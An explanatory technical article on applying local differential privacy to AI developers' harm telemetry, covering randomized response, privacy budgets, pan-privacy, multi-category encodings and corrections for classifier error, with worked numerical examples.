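# Monitoring harm in AI use with local differential privacy

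## What local differential privacy promises and what harm monitoring needs

Local differential privacy (LDP) is a way to collect statistics about a group of people without collecting their original records. Each person's device randomly alters its record by a publicly known rule and sends only the altered version. An analyst can correct for the rule and estimate totals from many records, but learns little from any single one. The idea began in survey research in the 1960s. Computer scientists gave it its present mathematical form in the 2000s and 2010s, and large technology companies now use it to learn how people use their products.

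AI developers have similar questions. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an estimated 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. That figure helps a developer decide how much effort to put into crisis responses. But the obvious way to produce it, running a detector over everyone's conversations, also gives the developer a list of users who may be suicidal. An employee could misuse the list, a hacker could steal it, or a court could demand it. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the figure without holding such a list.

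### Who holds the true records

Telemetry is data about how people use a product, sent back to its developer. The collector is whoever receives this data, usually the developer. Differential privacy has two versions, which differ in whether the collector sees the true data.

*What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) describes central differential privacy, in which a trusted agency gathers everyone's data and publishes statistics about it. The agency adds noise once, to the results, so that readers can infer little about any individual. Under local differential privacy, users keep their data and randomize it themselves, so what they send is already safe to publish. The local version suits people who don't trust the collector's intentions or its security. *Local Differential Privacy and Its Applications* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2020) notes that Google exposed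 private data of hundreds of thousands of Google+ users in 2018.

The Google study *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used the central version of differential privacy to analyze 2.1 million conversations in which people asked the Gemini chatbot to make or edit images. It used a method from *Urania* (2025) in which software groups similar conversations and releases noisy summaries of the groups. No person read a prompt or looked at an image, but Google's computers still processed the real conversations. The mathematical guarantee therefore covers the output of the analysis and gives no protection against Google itself.

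### Warner's spinner

Warner proposed the simplest local method in *Randomized Response* in 1965, before the term "local differential privacy" existed. It was meant for surveys on embarrassing subjects, where some people refuse to answer and others lie. Each respondent belongs to group A or group B and is given a spinner that points to A with probability *p* and to B otherwise. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to their own group. A "yes" could come from a member of A whose spinner landed on A or a member of B whose spinner landed on B, so the interviewer cannot tell which group the respondent belongs to.

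Warner also gave a mathematically equivalent version that is easier to follow, in which the respondent answers truthfully if the spinner points to "true" and lies if it points to "false". Below, ten people answer whether they have asked a chatbot for help with something harmful. Each spinner points to "true" with probability 0.75.

| Person | True answer | Spinner | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | true | yes |
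| 2 | yes | true | yes |
| 3 | yes | false | no |
| 4 | no | true | no |
| 5 | no | true | no |
| 6 | no | false | yes |
| 7 | no | true | no |
| 8 | no | false | yes |
| 9 | no | true | no |
| 10 | no | true | no |

The collector sees only the last column, which has four yeses, but it knows the spinner's probabilities and can use them to estimate how many people asked for such help. If nobody had asked, a quarter of the ten people, or 2.5 on average, would still say yes. Each person who did ask says yes with probability 0.75 instead of 0.25, which raises the expected count by 0.5. Four yeses are 1.5 more than 2.5, and dividing 1.5 by 0.5 gives an estimate of 3, which matches the true number.

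That was luck, because if person 9's spinner had landed on "false", there would have been five yeses and an estimate of five people. Two yeses would have given an estimate of minus one. Warner conceded that impossible estimates can occur but noted that they become very unlikely in large samples.

Large samples help because the spinners' errors are independent. Some change a no to a yes and others change a yes to a no, so in a large group most of them cancel. With ten people, the estimate is typically off by almost three people, which makes it close to useless. With a thousand, it is typically off by about 27 people. The group is a hundred times larger, but the error is only ten times larger. The error in the *share* therefore falls from 27 percentage points to under three, while individual answers remain as unreliable as before.

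Privacy still requires a larger sample. In Warner's example, with half the population in group A and *p* at 0.75, a survey needs about 400 people for the precision that 100 truthful direct answers would give. Warner thought the larger sample was often worthwhile because people do not always answer direct questions truthfully. Suppose a survey has 1,000 respondents, 60% of them belong to group A, and a tenth of those deny it. A spinner with *p* = 0.7 cuts the mean squared error by 60% compared with asking directly, provided that it persuades everyone to cooperate. Telemetry mostly lacks this benefit, because software on a device reports what it detects whether or not the user would find it embarrassing. The noise therefore makes the developer's estimates less precise and does little to make the reports more truthful, but it means the developer never holds a list of users' true answers.

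### The definition, and what epsilon measures

A randomizer is any procedure that turns a true value into a noisy report, and Warner's spinner is one. In the definition that Yang and colleagues give, a randomizer *M* satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for every pair of possible true values *v* and *v′* and every set *S* of possible reports,

$$\Pr[M(v) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(v') \in S].$$

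Here *M*(*v*) is the report that a user with true value *v* sends, Pr is the probability over the randomizer's random choices, and *e* is the constant 2.718 (approximately). Epsilon (ε ≥ 0) is the privacy budget, which limits how much more likely a report can be under one true value than under another. The inequality does not depend on how common a value is or on what the collector already knows.

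In the ten-person example, a "yes" has probability 0.75 if the truth is yes and 0.25 if it is no. The ratio is 3, and it is also 3 for a "no", so *e*^ε = 3 and ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Digalakis, Karystinos and Garofalakis (2021), in *Improved Pan-Private Stream Density Estimation*, get the same ε with two coins. The respondent tells the truth if the first coin lands heads and otherwise lets the second coin decide the answer. In general, randomized response (the standard name for Warner's method) satisfies ε-LDP when it gives the true answer with probability *e*^ε/(*e*^ε + 1).

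*Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (2014) explains that at ε = 0, the report must be independent of the truth. This is Warner's spinner at *p* = 1/2, which Warner wrote would give "no information at all". As ε grows without limit, the report can equal the truth.

The ratio also limits what a collector can conclude about one person. A single report can multiply or divide the collector's prior odds that a user has the trait by at most *e*^ε. If the collector starts from OpenAI's 0.15%, a "yes" through the 0.75 spinner raises the probability that this user belongs to the group to about 0.45%. The user can still credibly deny belonging to the group, because the denial is very probably true.

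Central differential privacy uses the same inequality, but *v* and *v′* are two databases that differ in one person's entry, and *M* is the analysis that produces the published results. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues describe a local randomizer as one that meets the central definition on a database of size one. The noise has to hide that one entry without other entries to help mask it, which greatly reduces accuracy.

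Tucker-Ray and colleagues published all their statistics within a total ε of 0.04. With randomized response at that ε, each user's report would be true 51% of the time. If 1,500 of a million users had the trait, there would be about 490,030 yeses, compared with about 490,000 if none had it. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that local methods need exponentially more data than central ones for some learning problems.

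### Why repeated reports use up privacy

Randomizing answers with a spinner protects a person well if they answer once, but not if they answer the same question thirty times. Suppose a device reports every day for a month, with a new spin each time. A user with the trait sends about 22 yeses and a user without it sends seven or eight, so the collector can easily tell them apart. Averaging over days removes the noise from one person's record, just as averaging over people removes it from the total.

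If a user sends several reports with budgets ε₁, ε₂ and so on, the reports together satisfy LDP with a budget equal to the sum, a rule called composition. Thirty reports at 1.1 each add up to 33, and a limit of *e*³³ on the ratio gives almost no protection. Budgets also add up across different questions. If a developer tracks eight kinds of harm and every device answers all eight at ε = 1.1, one round uses a budget of 8.8 per device. An advertised ε therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it covers one answer, one day or everything a user will ever send.

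### Four things a developer may mean by monitoring

A developer monitoring harm may want to count cases of a harm it has already defined, detect a rise in that harm, discover a harm that nobody has listed, or identify the people or accounts responsible. These tasks require different information from the data, and LDP affects them differently.

Counting a known harm most closely resembles Warner's survey. The developer fixes a question, and a detector answers it for each user or conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers of this sort, each of which detects one specific type of harm. The developer wants to know the prevalence, the share of users or conversations that show the harm. Suppose a million users answer through the 0.75 spinner. If 1,500 of them are in the group, as OpenAI's figure implies, the collector should expect 250,750 yeses. If nobody is,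 the collector should expect 250,000. The difference is 750 reports, while chance alone typically moves the total by more than 400 in either direction. This noise would hardly matter for a trait that 30% of people share.

The correction for the spinner also does not remove the detector's own mistakes. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless user in a thousand adds about 1,000 false cases to the 1,500 real ones, however many people report. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

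A count of flags may not measure harm, either. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that telemetry cannot show psychological harm, because the same affectionate reply may be harmless to one user and feed another's dependence. They instead check the model's responses for eight risky behaviours, such as claiming emotions or presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships. Their best detector reached a precision of 0.86 (the share of its flags that were right) and a recall of 0.76 (the share of true cases it found), averaged over the eight behaviours. Precision would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, where most of these behaviours are rarer, because the test responses came from prompts written to provoke them.

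Detecting a rise is easier in one respect, because an overcount that is the same every week cancels out of the comparison. The noise does not cancel, because it differs from week to week. An increase from 0.15% to 0.20% of a million users would be a serious deterioration, but it would add only 250 yeses to the total in the example. The detector must also stay the same, and OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones as its tools change. The result also depends on what is counted. Akpinar and colleagues found that flags cluster within conversations, so a jump in flagged responses might come from a few very long exchanges and not from more people at risk.

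A survey cannot discover an unlisted harm, because someone has to think of a question before putting it on the spinner. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic searches for such "unknown unknowns". A model summarizes each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title for each group so that an analyst can browse them. One group was titled "Formulaic content generation for SEO", meaning text meant to raise websites in search rankings. The system also exposed a network of automated accounts producing such spam, a pattern that was not visible in any single conversation.

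All of this monitoring requires access to the text of conversations. Clio protects users with instructions to leave out private details, minimum group sizes and a final automated check. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Clio's rich descriptions make formal guarantees such as differential privacy difficult to apply. Half a year later, *Urania* provided a formal guarantee in the central model, where the software can read the conversations before the privacy protection is applied.

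Identifying those responsible is a separate task and a large part of safety teams' work. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026 and 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded. In its account of influence operations and other misuse, Anthropic describes using Clio, classifiers and summaries of many conversations to find, investigate and ban particular accounts.

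LDP exists to prevent this kind of inference. A developer that acted on every "yes" in the million-user example would reach 1,125 of the 1,500 people it was looking for, but also 249,625 others, or about 222 wrong people for every right one. Sometimes, though, a developer needs to know about a single user. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* describes a user whose conversations alarmed employees months before a shooting in February 2026 that killed eight people. OpenAI's standard for going to the police was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and it contacted them only after the attack. The staff were debating what one known person might do, and an estimate of how many users write about violence could not have settled that.

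## Deciding whom the noise protects against and where to add it

A hosted chatbot runs on its provider's servers, which have to process a prompt to answer it. LDP cannot hide the prompt from those servers, however much noise the provider adds to its telemetry, but it can limit what other people learn from the records kept afterwards.

### Threats that come after the answer

*Pan-Private Uniformity Testing* (Amin, Joseph and Mao, 2019) names three ways data can escape an operator that users trusted at first: a subpoena, a change of ownership, and "mission creep", in which the operator finds new uses for the data. *Pan-Private Streaming Algorithms* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) gives an example from major league baseball. Players gave urine samples for a statistical study of drug use, but the samples later became part of a criminal investigation, which breached the privacy of 104 players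 who had tested positive.

Chatbot logs already end up in court. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post review that found them cited in 12 cases over two years. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. In December 2026 a California judge ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations with the shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI's staff had debated reporting the shooter to the police.

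Insiders and thieves can read users' chats without a court order. Two users allege in a proposed class action that outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). In December 2024, the chatbot provider WotNot accidentally exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs (Tran, Lu and colleagues, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, 2025).

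Noise helps against all of these people only if the readable conversations no longer exist. Otherwise, a court could demand the transcripts or a thief could copy them, and neither would need the randomized flag.

### What users expect of their logs

Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 people in the US who use ChatGPT at least monthly, and 82% of them rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Their agreement that their chats would stay private averaged 40 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement). Still, 47% had used the chatbot for health or wellness advice and about a quarter for mental health support.

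Each respondent also judged 30 short scenarios in which someone obtained their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied in the recipient and its location, the purpose, the type of conversation, and the safeguards. Only the safeguards, which were consent, anonymization and the removal of personal details, made a detectable difference. Respondents judged a hospital no more favorably than an insurance company, and studying the risks of AI no more favorably than personalizing advertising. A developer's promise to use conversations only for safety therefore probably won't reassure many people.

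The safeguards had small effects, though. Collecting data without telling users lowered a scenario's appropriateness rating by about four points out of 100, and leaving personal details in lowered it by two. Even with all the safeguards in place, the baseline scenario scored about 41, on the disapproving side of the midpoint. All the scenarios involved actual conversations, so the survey doesn't show how people would feel about a noisy yes or no. Legal consent is separate from approval, and MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that a plaintiff had accepted terms under which it may disclose prompts to third parties.

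### Three places for the randomizer

Adding the noise on the user's own device is the strictest choice. The app displays both sides of the conversation, so a detector inside it can label the conversation, and the app can randomize the label before sending it. The app can also enforce the privacy budget. In *PLDP-IDS* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026), each client keeps a history of its reports and sends no more if another would exceed its budget. A dishonest server can then still spoil the statistics, but it cannot extract more than the budget allows. With a hosted model, however, the provider has already processed the same conversation, so the noise adds little protection unless the provider discards the text. The user gets the full local guarantee only if the model also runs on the device.

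An app that reports once a month has to store what happened during the month, which creates a privacy risk on the device itself. In *Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics*, Feldman, McMillan and colleagues (2025) consider a computer in a public library, where the next visitor might inspect its memory. They prove that if noise alone has to protect the memory against repeated inspection, the error in a simple count grows with the square root of the number of time steps. The device can avoid this growth in error by encrypting its memory with a key that cannot decrypt it and refreshing the encryption at every step, so that an intruder cannot see whether anything changed.

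A business customer can also host the randomizer. Many companies route their employees' requests through their own gateway, which could run the detector, randomize the labels and forward them to the provider. This suits customers who keep their own logs and have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. It protects employees from provider staff who later look at the labels and from anyone who breaches the provider, but not from their employer, who can read their requests and the responses.

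If the employees accept that, the company doesn't need to randomize each label. It can count the affected employees and add noise once to the total, as in central differential privacy. The provider would still receive only noisy numbers. For 500 employees at ε = 1, the count would typically be off by 1.4 people, compared with about 21 if the gateway randomized every employee's answer separately.

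The remaining option is for the provider to add the noise when it logs the label. Its server answers the prompt, runs the detector, randomizes the label, writes the noisy label to the log and deletes the text. The provider collects the true text first, so this is not strictly LDP. However, a person who obtains the log a year later sees only noisy labels, as a collector under LDP would.

Deletion is the hard part, because a chatbot that lets users reopen old conversations has to store them, and backups and error logs may hold further copies. Deletion also prevents the developer from rechecking old conversations with a better detector. It may also cause legal trouble, since a company facing a lawsuit can have a duty to preserve evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that news publishers asked a judge to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting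 ChatGPT logs, among other things.

### Pan-privacy

A provider that deletes the text may still need to keep something between one conversation and the next, such as a running count. Dwork and colleagues introduced pan-privacy for this situation. An algorithm is pan-private if the state it keeps in memory is itself differentially private, along with its published results. Write *I*(*S*, *t*) for the state after the first *t* records of a stream *S*, and *O*(*S*) for the final output. For any two neighbouring streams *S* and *S′*, any time *t* and any set *E* of possible pairs of state and output, pan-privacy against one intrusion requires

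$$\Pr[(I(S,t),\,O(S)) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[(I(S',t),\,O(S')) \in E].$$

Which streams count as neighbours depends on what the guarantee protects. Dwork and colleagues let them differ in everything that one user contributes.

Suppose a provider wants to know how many users have had at least one conversation that its detector flagged. In this method, the server keeps a table with one bit per user and initially sets each bit by flipping a fair coin. Whenever a user has a flagged conversation, the server redraws that user's bit with probability 1/2 + ε/4 of getting a 1. At ε = 0.5, that probability is 62.5%. If a tenth of users have had a flagged conversation, the expected share of 1s in the table is 51.25%. The server uses the actual share of 1s to estimate how many users have had a flagged conversation. It adds a little more noise before publishing the estimate, which brings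 the total privacy budget to 2ε.

Each new draw replaces the old one, so the bit for a user with fifty flagged conversations has the same distribution as the bit for a user with one. An intruder who copies the table learns little about either user. Keeping full records of a small random sample of users would not give this protection, because a subpoena would expose everyone in the sample. Dwork and colleagues are also not satisfied with secret storage, such as a hidden decryption key, because whatever forces a company to hand over its data can also force it to hand over the key.

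The table protects against only one unannounced look. Someone who copies it on Monday and again on Friday can compare the copies, and any bit that changed belongs to a user who had a flagged conversation in between. Digalakis and colleagues distinguish this case from an announced intrusion such as a subpoena, after which the server can re-randomize its state. Hacks are rarely announced, and an employee with permanent access can look at the table every day.

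Amin and colleagues proved that pure pan-privacy against several unannounced intrusions is equivalent to a form of local privacy. A provider that fears repeated intrusions may as well randomize every record separately. If it fears only one, pan-privacy can require fewer records. Amin and colleagues studied tests of whether data are spread evenly over a set of categories. With eight times as many categories, such a test needs about 2.8 times as many records under central privacy, four times as many under pan-privacy and eight times as many under local privacy.

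Pan-privacy also assumes that the server reads a record, updates its state and discards the record in one indivisible step. Without an assumption like this, an intruder could read the raw data. A user who chooses this design has to trust the provider when it processes the data, but is protected against whoever later controls what the provider has stored.

### One conversation, one user or a few weeks

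A privacy guarantee also has to specify how much of a person's activity it covers. Suppose a user discusses suicidal thoughts with a chatbot every week for a year, and the app uses the 0.75 spinner (ε of about 1.1) to report each week whether such a conversation took place.

Event-level privacy protects a single record. The collector cannot be confident that the conversation happened in any particular week, but over the year this user sends about 39 yeses, compared with about 13 from a user with no such conversations. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Release of Data Streams under both Centralized and Local Differential Privacy*, defend event-level privacy with the example of people who don't mind disclosing their routine trip to work but want to hide an occasional detour. Event-level privacy is not enough for this user, who needs to hide the routine itself.

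User-level privacy protects everything a user ever sends. To keep the whole year within the same ε of 1.1 by dividing it equally among the 52 reports, the app would have to send the true answer only 50.5% of the time. If the reports never end, no fixed share of the budget is small enough, and *Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams* notes that the noise would have to be infinite. Dwork's table avoids this problem by storing one bit per user instead of 52 reports, but users must trust the provider while it processes their conversations. User-level privacy can also protect only part of what a person sends if they use several accounts. OpenDP's *The Local Model* points out that for someone who opens a new account for every taxi trip, it protects little more than a single trip.

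Kellaris and colleagues proposed w-event privacy as a compromise. It protects whatever happens within any *w* consecutive time steps, and *LDP-IDS* (2022) adapted it to the local model. If *w* is four weeks and the budget is split evenly across them, each report is true about 57% of the time, and any four consecutive weeks are as well protected as a single week was under event-level privacy. But over the year the user still sends about 30 yeses, compared with 22 for an unaffected user. Either count typically varies by three or four by chance, so the difference is enough to raise a suspicion of a long-lasting problem but not to confirm it.

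Du and colleagues let every user choose a window and a budget, so that people with long-lasting problems can ask for longer protection. But the scheme treats those choices as public, so if people with more sensitive data choose stronger protection, the choice itself reveals something about their data.

### What ε means for one person

With randomized response, a reported "yes" multiplies the odds that a user has the trait by *e*^ε. Suppose that 100 of a million users, or one in 10,000, have asked for help with a particular crime. The table gives results for this case, assuming that the detector makes no mistakes and each user reports once.

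| ε | Chance that a report is true | Yeses from the 100 | Yeses from everyone else | Probability that a "yes" is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 73 | 268,914 | 0.027% (2.7 in 10,000) |
| 3 | 95.3% | 95 | 47,421 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99 | 6,692 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 100 | 45 | 69% |

At ε = 1, a "yes" is almost no evidence against the person who sent it, but at ε = 10, which Google has used for its Gboard keyboard, a "yes" is more likely true than false, so the collector effectively has a list of suspects.

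A small ε therefore prevents anyone from identifying offenders from the records, as intended. The developer could raise ε until its safety team can identify them, but a hacker or a court with the same records could then identify them too, along with the users who wrote about suicide. The provider of a hosted model can still act while it has the text, for example by refusing a request or showing a crisis line, and then log only the noisy report.

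## Turning a conversation into a noisy report

Software has to reduce each conversation to a label before a device or server can randomize anything. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) did this with automated classifiers, which processed about 1.5 million interactions with Anthropic's Claude from eight days in December 2025. An initial screen selected 7.35% of the interactions, and no person reviewed the raw text.

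Local differential privacy adds three steps after a conversation is labeled. *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (Wang, Blocki and colleagues, 2017) calls them encoding, perturbing and aggregating. The device writes the label in a fixed format, then randomizes it. The collector adds up the reports and corrects the total for the noise.

Classifiers usually label messages or conversations, while each user might send one report a week, so before encoding a report the developer needs a rule for what to count, such as "yes if the classifier flagged any conversation this week". The choice affects the figures. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. Counting any flag as a "yes" also makes false reports more likely for users with more conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation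 in a thousand, and its errors are independent, a user with twenty harmless conversations a week has a 2% chance of a false "yes".

### Correcting a yes-or-no count

Suppose *T* of *n* users have a true label of "yes". Each device reports the true label with probability *p* = *e*^ε/(1 + *e*^ε) and the opposite otherwise. The *T* users produce *Tp* yeses on average and the others produce (*n* − *T*)(1 − *p*), so the expected number of yeses *Y* is

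$$E[Y] = n(1-p) + T(2p-1).$$

The collector knows *n* and *p* and observes *Y*, so it can solve for *T*:

$$\hat{T} = \frac{Y - n(1-p)}{2p-1}.$$

This estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions equals *T*. Its spread also follows from *p*. A report is a "yes" with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, and in both cases its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The users' random choices are independent, so the variance of *Y* is *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing by (2*p* − 1)² and substituting for *p* gives

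$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{T}) = \frac{n\,e^{\varepsilon}}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon/2}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

With a million users, the standard error is about 960 users at ε = 1 and about 1,980 at ε = 0.5. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that these reporting probabilities minimize the estimator's error, so a developer can't do better by adjusting the spinner.

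The standard error does not depend on *T*, so the noise is as large for a rare harm as for a common one. The next section shows which harms are common enough to detect.

Small counts also produce many negative estimates. Replacing these with zero is harmless in a single dashboard chart, but it biases averages upward. If the true count is 100 and the standard error is 960, it raises the long-run average from 100 to about 435. The developer should store the negative estimates unchanged and replace them with zero only for display.

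### Labels with many categories

A developer usually wants to know which harm occurred. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren and Ebrahimi (2026) sorted 2,123 real conversations with the companion chatbot Replika into nine categories: eight kinds of harm, such as manipulation or self-harm, and "no harm". A device could report one of these categories.

Generalized randomized response extends the spinner to *d* categories. The device reports the true category with probability *e*^ε/(*e*^ε + *d* − 1) and each of the others with probability 1/(*e*^ε + *d* − 1). With nine categories and ε = 1, it reports the true category about 25% of the time and each wrong category about 9% of the time.

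The correction resembles the one for yes-or-no labels. Let *C* be the number of reports that support a category, *p* the probability that a user in the category sends such a report, and *q* the probability that any other user does. Wang and colleagues prove that (*C* − *nq*)/(*p* − *q*) is an unbiased estimate of the category's count. For a rare category its variance is approximately *nq*(1 − *q*)/(*p* − *q*)². With generalized randomized response this becomes

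$$n\,\frac{d-2+e^{\varepsilon}}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2},$$

which grows with every category the developer adds, because the truth gets harder to pick out from the alternatives.

Optimized unary encoding avoids this growth. The device writes the label as a row of *d* bits, with a 1 in the position of the true category and 0s elsewhere, and randomizes each bit separately. The 1 stays a 1 with probability 1/2, and each 0 becomes a 1 with probability 1/(*e*^ε + 1), or 27% at ε = 1. The method uses the whole privacy budget to keep the 0s accurate because nearly all users have a 0 for any rare harm, and those 0s produce most of the noise. The variance for a rare category is 4*ne*^ε/(*e*^ε − 1)², regardless of the number of categories.

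The table gives the standard error of a rare category's count for a million users at ε = 1.

| Categories | Generalized randomized response | Optimized unary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 960 | 1,919 |
| 9 | 1,814 | 1,919 |
| 32 | 3,329 | 1,919 |
| 1,024 | 18,630 | 1,919 |

Generalized randomized response is the better choice when *d* is less than 3*e*^ε + 2, which means up to six categories at ε = 0.5, ten at ε = 1 and 24 at ε = 2. This limit matters for proposals such as *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2026), which would run language models on users' own hardware and report the topic of each query through generalized randomized response. This works well with a short list of topics, but with a thousand topics the error is almost ten times larger than necessary.

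Unary encoding sends one bit per category, so a report takes nine bits for nine harms but a million bits for a list of a million phrases. Local hashing gets the same variance with a much shorter message. Each device picks a random hash function, a rule that assigns every category to one of a few buckets. It finds the bucket of its true category, applies generalized randomized response to the bucket number, and sends the result along with the hash function. The collector counts the report as support for every category in the reported bucket. Two harms may share a bucket on one device, but other devices use other functions, so the overlaps average out. The best number of buckets is about *e*^ε + 1, which rounds to four at ε = 1.

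Neither rule gives the lowest possible error for a list of nine categories. Pan (2026), in *Strict Optimality of Frequency and Distribution Estimation Under Local Differential Privacy*, proved how small the total squared error over all categories can be and showed that a method called Subset Selection achieves this minimum. The device reports a random set of *k* categories, and any set that contains the true category is *e*^ε times as likely to be reported as any set that does not. For nine categories at ε = 1, the best *k* is two, and the standard error for a rare category falls from 1,814 to about 1,640. With a hundred categories, the squared error of optimized unary encoding is already within 3% of the minimum. For long lists, Pan recommends an improved form of hashing that comes within 0.1% of the minimum and needs only short messages.

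All of these methods assume that each user has exactly one label, but OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one kind of risk, for example self-harm and emotional reliance. Putting two 1s in such a user's unary code would weaken the privacy guarantee. The proof relies on any two users' codes differing in at most two positions, and if they can differ in four, the true ε doubles. The developer could instead collect only each user's most severe harm, which undercounts the rest. It could also ask eight separate yes-or-no questions, but dividing ε = 1 among them raises the standard error to about 8,000. If each device instead answers one of the eight, chosen at random, with the full privacy budget, the standard error falls to about 2,700. This is still higher than with a single nine-way label, but the method counts every harm.

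Severity levels are ordered, so reporting "high" for "very high" is a smaller mistake than reporting "none". *Bipartite Randomized Response Mechanism for Local Differential Privacy* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives several values near the true one the same high probability of being reported as the true value. This keeps individual reports closer to the truth, but it may not make the total for each level more accurate, because neighbouring levels become harder to tell apart.

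### Classifier mistakes do not average out

So far we have assumed that the classifier's labels are correct. Suppose that one user in 10,000 shows a certain harm, and that the classifier catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it flags 90 of the 100 who show the harm and about 1,000 who don't, so only about 8% of the users it flags show the harm.

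A larger sample does not help. With 100 million users and ε = 1, the standard error from randomization falls to about 0.01% of users, so the collector would get a fairly precise estimate of the number of flagged users. But that number is about 109,000, while only 10,000 users show the harm.

In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 1.5 million user messages for hostility towards chatbots. Their text patterns for identity-based hate matched 0.010% of the messages, but when a language model checked 76 of the matches, it judged only one to be genuine. The patterns for attempts to override a chatbot's rules were more accurate, with 82% of the checked matches genuine. A modern classifier would probably make fewer mistakes than pattern matching, but Ren and Ebrahimi tested 20 language models as judges and found that even the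 stronger ones flagged harmless conversations.

Zeng and colleagues discovered the problem by opening the flagged messages. A collector of noisy reports cannot do this, because at a small ε nearly every "yes" comes from a harmless user, and the text should already be gone.

Any recheck therefore has to happen before the randomizer runs. A slower and more careful model could recheck each flagged conversation while the text is still available. Tests by Akpinar and colleagues on real conversations suggest that such a recheck rejects many of their classifiers' extra flags. If the recheck kept 95% of the real cases in the example and removed 90% of the false flags, 46% of the remaining flags would be real.

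### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows how often the classifier errs, it can also correct the total. Epidemiologists use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test catches, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. If *f* is the share of users whom the classifier flags, the corrected prevalence is

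$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

In the example, *f* is 0.109%, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.999. Subtracting the expected false flags in the numerator leaves 0.009%. Dividing by 0.899 accounts for the missed cases and gives 0.01%, the true prevalence. The correction for the spinner uses the same formula, with sensitivity and specificity both equal to *p*. The collector can correct first for the spinner and then for the classifier. The second correction raises the standard error for a million users from 960 to about 1,070.

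The developer sets the spinner's error rates but has to measure the classifier's. To measure specificity, people must read conversations and decide which are harmless. With 100,000 hand-checked harmless conversations, the estimated rate of false flags has a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, as large as the prevalence in the example. Real reviews are much smaller. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot, clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations without seeing the automated labels. That sample could only support an upper bound of 0.5% on the share of conversations with a missed case, which is 50 times the example's prevalence. With very few labels, the formula can produce negative rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to errors in product recommendations, and where specificity was estimated from three labels, three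 of four corrected rates were negative.

The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same after the developer measures them. The table shows what happens when the rates change but the developer keeps using the old ones. In every row, 100 of a million users show the harm, and the figures are averages with no noise from randomization.

| Change in the classifier's behaviour | Users flagged | Corrected estimate |
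|---|---|---|
| None | 1,090 | 100 |
| Catches 80% of real cases instead of 90% | 1,080 | 89 |
| Wrongly flags 0.15% of harmless users instead of 0.10% | 1,590 | 656 |
| Wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless users instead of 0.10% | 590 | −456 |

A drop in sensitivity has little effect here, but a tiny rise in the false-flag rate looks like a sixfold increase in harm. That rate can rise without any change to the classifier. In the audit by Zeng and colleagues, fiction, role-play, quotations and translation requests counted as false matches, so a popular new role-play prompt could raise the rate within days. The developer cannot tell from noisy reports whether this happened or whether more people are in danger.

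The correction fails when the classifier finds some traffic harder to judge than other traffic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) had one language model grade two others on biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the denominator of the formula, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, reusing one model's error rates for the other led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was better. A change in prevalence alone does not cause this problem. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the share of positive cases in the labelled data from 30% to 70%, while the share in the test data stayed near 51%, and the correction remained almost unbiased.

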